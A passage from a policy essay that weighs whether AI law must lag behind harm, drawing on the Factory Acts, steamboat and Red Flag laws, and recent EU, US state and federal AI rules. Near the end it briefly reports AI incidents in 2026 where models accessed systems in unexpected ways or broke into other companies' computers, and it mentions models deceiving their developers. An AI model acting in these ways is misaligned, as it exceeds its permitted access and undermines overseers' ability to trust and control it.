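The economist John Cochrane, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, has attacked the July 2026 statement. In a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he accepts that AI may be a defining technology of the age. But he sees no sign yet of the mass unemployment that the signatories fear, and he advises that "You have to wait and see."

Cochrane thinks anyone who wants to regulate should first document a market failure, then show that a rule would fix it and consider how the rule itself could fail. He accuses the signatories of skipping these steps. Aeroplanes were dangerous at first too, he says, and people solved the problems as they met them. He also considers the mills, despite their dangers and long hours, far better than the farm labour of the time.

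He particularly dislikes requiring companies to get a regulator's approval before they release a model. Chatbots are a means of communication, and he expects a government with that power to use it for censorship. He also suspects that companies which have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models and data centres want regulation to keep out competitors. In his view, governments usually slow a technology to protect somebody, and a country that slows AI will not stop China from developing it.

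Other writers share his distrust of early rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) contends that the instinct to legislate usually "outruns its justification". The Adam Smith Institute's *We do rather love this debate over AI and regulation* claims that societies have only ever considered regulating a technology after it became popular. In its example, Britain did not extend its laws against driving a steam engine while drunk to cars until 1925, and did not test drivers' competence until 1934. The institute thinks that "there can be no other way in a market economy", but these dates could equally be a reason to legislate sooner.

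*Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects to how critics of AI use history and disputes that British wages stagnated for half a century while factory owners took the gains. It cites research that found large material gains after 1820, even after allowing for health and the environment. It adds that labour productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830, so there was little new output for anyone to take.

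If ITIF is right, people shouldn't cite fifty years of stagnant wages as a forecast for AI. But the argument from the Factory Acts doesn't depend on stagnant wages, because average wages can rise while nine-year-olds work fourteen hours a day. ITIF's account also leaves out the factory laws.

Cochrane's objections are more relevant. His demand for evidence sounds reasonable, but somebody has to collect it, as the factory inspectors eventually did, and a government that waits for proof before it appoints anyone may wait for decades. His fear of censorship is a good reason to keep regulators away from a chatbot's political answers, but a weaker one for stopping them from testing whether a model can help someone break into a power station's computers.

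Waiting also doesn't prevent large companies from using regulation for their own benefit. The US Meat Inspection Act of 1906 followed a scandal over conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants. Lindsey recounts that the largest packers first opposed it, then supported it once they had made sure taxpayers would pay for the inspections.

### Red flags and steamboats

Early rules can do harm of their own. Nardinelli gives a small example from the Factory Act of 1874, which raised the minimum working age from eight to ten but exempted children who started before 1875. Many children went to work early so they could keep working once the new rule applied. Similarly, an AI company that knows when a new rule takes effect could rush out a model before then.

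Britain's Red Flag Acts are a better-known warning. According to Lindsey, the Locomotive Act of 1865 required every self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom walked at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The Act limited speed to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. One MP objected that a vehicle doing ten miles an hour would obstruct London's traffic less than one doing two.

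The MPs had steam engines of up to fourteen tons in mind. By the 1890s, inventors had built cars that weighed about a ton, but the same speed limits applied to them. Parliament did not raise the limit to fourteen miles an hour until 1896. Many people have since blamed the Acts for Britain losing its early lead in cars to France, Germany and the United States, but Lindsey does not try to prove this.

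Road engines had already killed people by 1865, so the Act was partly a reaction. It also regulated cars in advance, but only by accident, since they did not yet exist in their modern form. The railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages had lobbied for the Act, which supports Cochrane's suspicion about whom such rules protect.

Unlike the slow Factory Acts, the American steamboat law came quickly after a disaster but was weak. In April 1838, the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law that July, but it required only that boilers be safe and lifeboats "suitable", without defining either word. Local judges chose the inspectors. Most people who understood steamboats had a financial interest in building them, which disqualified them, so some inspectors had doubtful credentials.

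In July 1852, at least seventy people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay*, which had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. Thirty-three days later, Congress passed a second law, which required detailed boiler tests and licences for pilots and engineers, but enforcement remained local. In 1865, the *Sultana*, carrying far too many passengers and running on a badly patched boiler, exploded near Memphis, and probably more than 1,700 people died. Congress finally created a central inspection service in 1871.

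These laws were all reactive, so they can't prove that anticipatory rules work, but they are a good argument against waiting to see. Congress acted only after it had seen the explosions, and it still needed three laws and thirty-three years to get inspection right, about as long as Britain and France needed for their factories.

Parliament also took thirty-one years to undo the speed limits of 1865. A legislature may leave a first law in place for a generation whether that law is too weak or too strict, so there is reason to build a revision date into any early AI law. Lindsey likewise wants governments to review and update AI rules regularly.

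### How the forecast and the warning fit together

People often argue that governments must act early on AI because law always lags behind technology. Taken literally, these two claims conflict, because urging early action is pointless if delay is inevitable. If early action is possible, law will lag behind AI only if nobody heeds the warning.

The history supports the conditional version of the argument. Parliament could have kept the paid inspectors in Robert Owen's bill, but the mill owners' lobbying made that unlikely, and France and Prussia put off inspection too. A warning about AI can change the outcome only if it gives legislators a reason to act that outweighs similar pressure.

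A law passed after a technology has caused harm can also prevent harm from later products. The US drug law of 1906 left the government to prove that a product was harmful. Under a 1938 law, Lindsey notes, a manufacturer must prove that a new drug is safe before selling it. That law came too late for people injured by earlier drugs, but it protects people from unsafe new ones. An AI law that required tests before each release could work the same way, even if the first models had already done damage.

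Early rules are also hard to defend politically, because if they work, the harm doesn't happen and opponents can say it never would have. The Red Flag Acts are remembered for the man with the flag, and nobody knows how many accidents they prevented. Legislators who expect little credit for prevention may prefer to wait for a disaster, or to pass an early law without paying for inspectors.

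## What AI law has done so far

By December 2026, legislators in Europe and the United States had passed enough AI laws to test the forecast that enforceable rules come only after large-scale damage. The test requires defining "large scale" in advance. For harms to individuals, a thousand documented victims is a low but workable threshold. For catastrophes, the test can use California law's threshold of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does over $1 billion of damage.

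The table applies these thresholds. The EU AI Act takes up three rows because its parts address different harms.

| Law | Harm addressed | Already large-scale? | Proposed | Adopted or signed | In force | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Catastrophes from powerful models | No (anticipatory) | April 2021, chapter added later | June 2024 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | EU AI Office |
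| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Unfair or unsafe decisions about jobs, loans and benefits | Yes, for benefits (reactive) | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | Mainly national authorities |
| EU AI Act, ban on "nudification" | Sexual deepfakes | Yes (reactive) | 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 | Mainly national authorities |
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophes from frontier AI | No (anticipatory) | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | State attorney general |
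| California SB 53 | Catastrophes from frontier AI | No (anticipatory) | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophes from frontier AI | No (anticipatory) | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | State attorney general and a new state office |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes | Yes (reactive) | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2025, platform duties from May 2026 | Federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission |
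| California SB 243 | Self-harm linked to companion chatbots | Unclear (several deaths alleged) | January 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 | Injured users, through lawsuits |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Biased hiring software | Unclear (nobody had counted) | February 2020 | December 2021 | January 2023, enforced from July 2023 | City consumer and worker department |

### The EU AI Act is partly both

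The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That timing makes the Act look like the clearest case of a legislature acting early, but the proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The Council, which represents the EU's governments, and the Parliament added that chapter during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing on the law's timetable.

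The added chapter is anticipatory. Companies with the most powerful models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, when no AI model was known to have caused a catastrophe large enough to meet California's definition.

Much of the rest of the Act responded to harm that had already happened. The Dutch tax authority had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and had used a risk-scoring system to choose whom to investigate. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, three months before the Commission's proposal. Under the Act, AI that helps decide who receives public benefits is "high-risk", as is AI that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. The Act also bans companies from scraping photographs off the internet to build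 facial recognition databases. The American company Clearview AI had collected about three billion photographs this way by early 2020.

In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission had published the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Spanish law firm Garrigues reports that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 and that the amendments took effect on 27 July. That was six days before companies would have had to comply with the original rules.

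The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, is now 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. The deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, notes that the EU withdrew nothing already in force.

One official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the Parliament's briefing. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo says she thinks the amendments are more cosmetic than real and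 that Brussels mainly gained time. She also thinks the Act regulates too much, so she isn't asking for faster enforcement.

The same amendments added a rule that was plainly reactive. In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The Commission's proposal, published weeks earlier, had not mentioned such images. The final text banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the ban covers selling these systems as well as using them. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, joining eight others in force since February 2025, according to the European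 Commission's *AI Act*.

The EU can legislate within months of a scandal when the rule is narrow and few businesses object. But it postponed the high-risk rules, which affect banks, hospitals and employers across the continent, even though some of the harm they address predates the Act.

### California and New York

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down and to hire outside auditors. The state could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the training cost for a first violation.

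California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within fifteen days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. But it doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

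A million dollars means little to these companies. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

New York weakened its bill too. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The law will not take effect until January 2027. Companies will then have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

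Robert Owen's factory bill lost its paid inspectors in much the same way, but his supporters waited four years for the weaker law, while Wiener waited one. Both states also acted before any catastrophe, which Parliament never did for the mills.

### The laws that followed the harm

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the best American example of a reactive AI rule. In December 2017 the journalist Samantha Cole reported in *Motherboard* that a Reddit user was using AI to put actresses' faces onto pornographic videos. Two years later the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. By 2025 the problem had reached schools. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, surveyed people aged 13 to 20, and about one in seventeen said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

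President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. Publishing a real or AI-made intimate image of someone without their consent immediately became a federal crime. Platforms had a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a complaint.

California's law on companion chatbots is harder to classify. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company that October. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the California bill, SB 243, three months later. Since January 2026, the law has required companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors, every three hours, that they are talking to a machine.

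The law followed particular deaths, but nobody had shown that chatbots had harmed a thousand people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These people may have been in distress before they opened the chatbot, so the figure does not show how many it harmed. The law is reactive if one earlier death is enough to make it so, but it may be anticipatory if the threshold is a thousand victims.

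### Washington relies on promises

The US has no federal law on the safety of frontier AI. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX-owned xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its terms as voluntary commitments.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the Accord's four parts. Companies should monitor what their models can do in sensitive areas such as biology and stop those models from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run these controls, an outside auditor should check them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee both. Several of the companies already did some of this.

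AI companies had disclosed a series of security incidents that summer. Basu calls the Accord Washington's response to a run of safety failures, but that is a reporter's interpretation. The best support for it is a December White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies agreed to announce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This commitment closely fits the incidents, though it doesn't prove that they prompted the Accord.

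The same statement set the first deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. No official can fine a company that misses these dates, and each company chooses its own auditor.

The administration prefers this arrangement. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the signing the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Basu notes that the Accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

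Congress has AI bills but has not enacted one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026 and none had reached the floor of the House. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

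Of these three proposals, the FRONTIER Act is the mildest, as it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take eighteen months to start.

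This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. The eighteen months therefore have no known start date and may never begin.

### Britain's own record

Britain has been slower than the EU to regulate frontier AI. In July 2024, ministers used the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, to promise requirements for developers of the most powerful models. By early 2026 they had not introduced a bill, and Parliament had passed no general AI law.

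In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share an intimate deepfake without consent, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended this to creating one. Parliament again dealt first with a harm that already had identifiable victims.

### How long the lags are now

For deepfakes, the legislative lag in US federal law was seven years and five months, from Samantha Cole's article in December 2017 to the Take It Down Act in May 2025. Some states were quicker, and Virginia had a law in force by July 2019. The federal enforcement lag was one year for platforms and zero for people who post the images, whom prosecutors could charge immediately. The Act did not end the coverage lag, since it does not ban the apps that make the images.

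Hiring software in the EU followed a different pattern. An early public warning came in October 2018, when Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, a legislative lag of nearly six years. Companies originally had two years from then to comply with the hiring rules, but the amendments extended the enforcement lag to three years and four months. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply eight months after that. If the EU keeps to these dates, the whole process will have taken just under ten years, compared with ninety-four for the factory laws.

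These totals depend on the starting date, as they did for the mills. Counting from May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation into biased software for predicting crime, would add more than two years. European law already banned sex discrimination in hiring, whether by a person or a program.

Ten years is still a long time for AI. Hardly anyone outside research had used a large language model in 2018, and by 2026 more than a billion people used AI.

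### Is this 1802 or 1833?

Between 1802 and 1833 Britain had factory laws but nobody whose main job was to enforce them. New York City's law on hiring software comes closest to repeating this. Employers who use such software must pay for a yearly bias audit and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only eighteen. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer can decide that its software plays too small a part in hiring for the law to apply.

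The city's consumer and worker department waited for complaints and received two in two years. A state audit in December 2025 re-examined 32 companies that the department had reviewed and found at least 17 likely violations, where the department had found one. The unpaid visitors who inspected mills under the 1802 Act would likewise have recorded few violations.

The EU AI Office is more like the factory inspectorate of 1833. It can demand documents, run its own tests on models, and order companies to restrict or withdraw their models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments gave the Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

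In 2024 the European Commission planned for its AI Office to have more than 140 staff. About two dozen companies had signed the Office's code of practice for general-purpose models by August 2025, so there would be several staff for each company, compared with one inspector for every thousand mills in 1833. But the 140 include lawyers, economists and administrators, and the Office also promotes the use of AI. Checks can also take much longer than they did in the mills. Testing one frontier model can take a specialist team weeks, while a factory inspector could see immediately that a nine-year-old was working at a spinning machine.

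National authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, are further behind. The Parliament's briefing lists setting up national oversight among the problems that led to the amendments.

Large fines also don't help if a company won't pay. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million under existing privacy law. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the decision unlawful and unenforceable.

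California's frontier AI law, SB 53, falls between the two dates. The attorney general can sue under it but must also enforce the rest of the state's laws, and SB 53 created no body of AI inspectors. In February 2026 an outside group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own published plan required. OpenAI denied it. The episode shows why it is useful to make companies publish their plans, since the Midas Project would otherwise have had nothing to compare the release with. It also shows how much the law relies on outside groups to spot possible violations.

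SB 53 may also have a gap like the one that left free children out of the 1802 Act. Companies must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A model that breaks into another company's computers but hurts nobody could fall outside both conditions. Companies disclosed incidents of roughly this kind in the summer of 2026, six months after the law took effect.

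### What would count against the forecast

SB 53 and the EU's rules on general-purpose models both bound companies before a catastrophe, but they don't refute the forecast, because it is about enforceable rules and not just when laws pass. The strongest evidence against it would be an official order or fine that made a company add a missing safeguard before anyone was hurt. The AI Office has had the power to do this only since August 2026, and four months is too short to judge its record. If a catastrophe happened and it then emerged that a company had ignored its published plan and that no official had checked, that would be strong evidence for the forecast.

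Laws on present harms have mostly come late, as the history of the Factory Acts would suggest. Deepfakes harmed people for years before Congress acted, and the EU's main protections against unfair hiring and lending software do not take effect until the end of 2027. Legislators have moved earlier than that history would suggest on harms that have not happened yet, but they have mostly asked companies to publish plans and report accidents.

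Cost may explain this better than foresight. SB 53 applies in full only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and it requires documents that several of them already produced. The EU's high-risk rules would change how thousands of ordinary businesses work, and those businesses have representatives in every member state. If cost is the reason, legislators will find it harder to pass an anticipatory rule that makes companies delay or withdraw a profitable model. The three bills in Congress would also be a better test than the laws already in force.

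Postponement can also turn an anticipatory rule into a reactive one. The EU has delayed its rules for AI in medical devices and machinery from August 2027 to August 2028. These uses of AI have not yet caused large numbers of documented injuries, but the delay adds a year in which they could do so before the rules apply.
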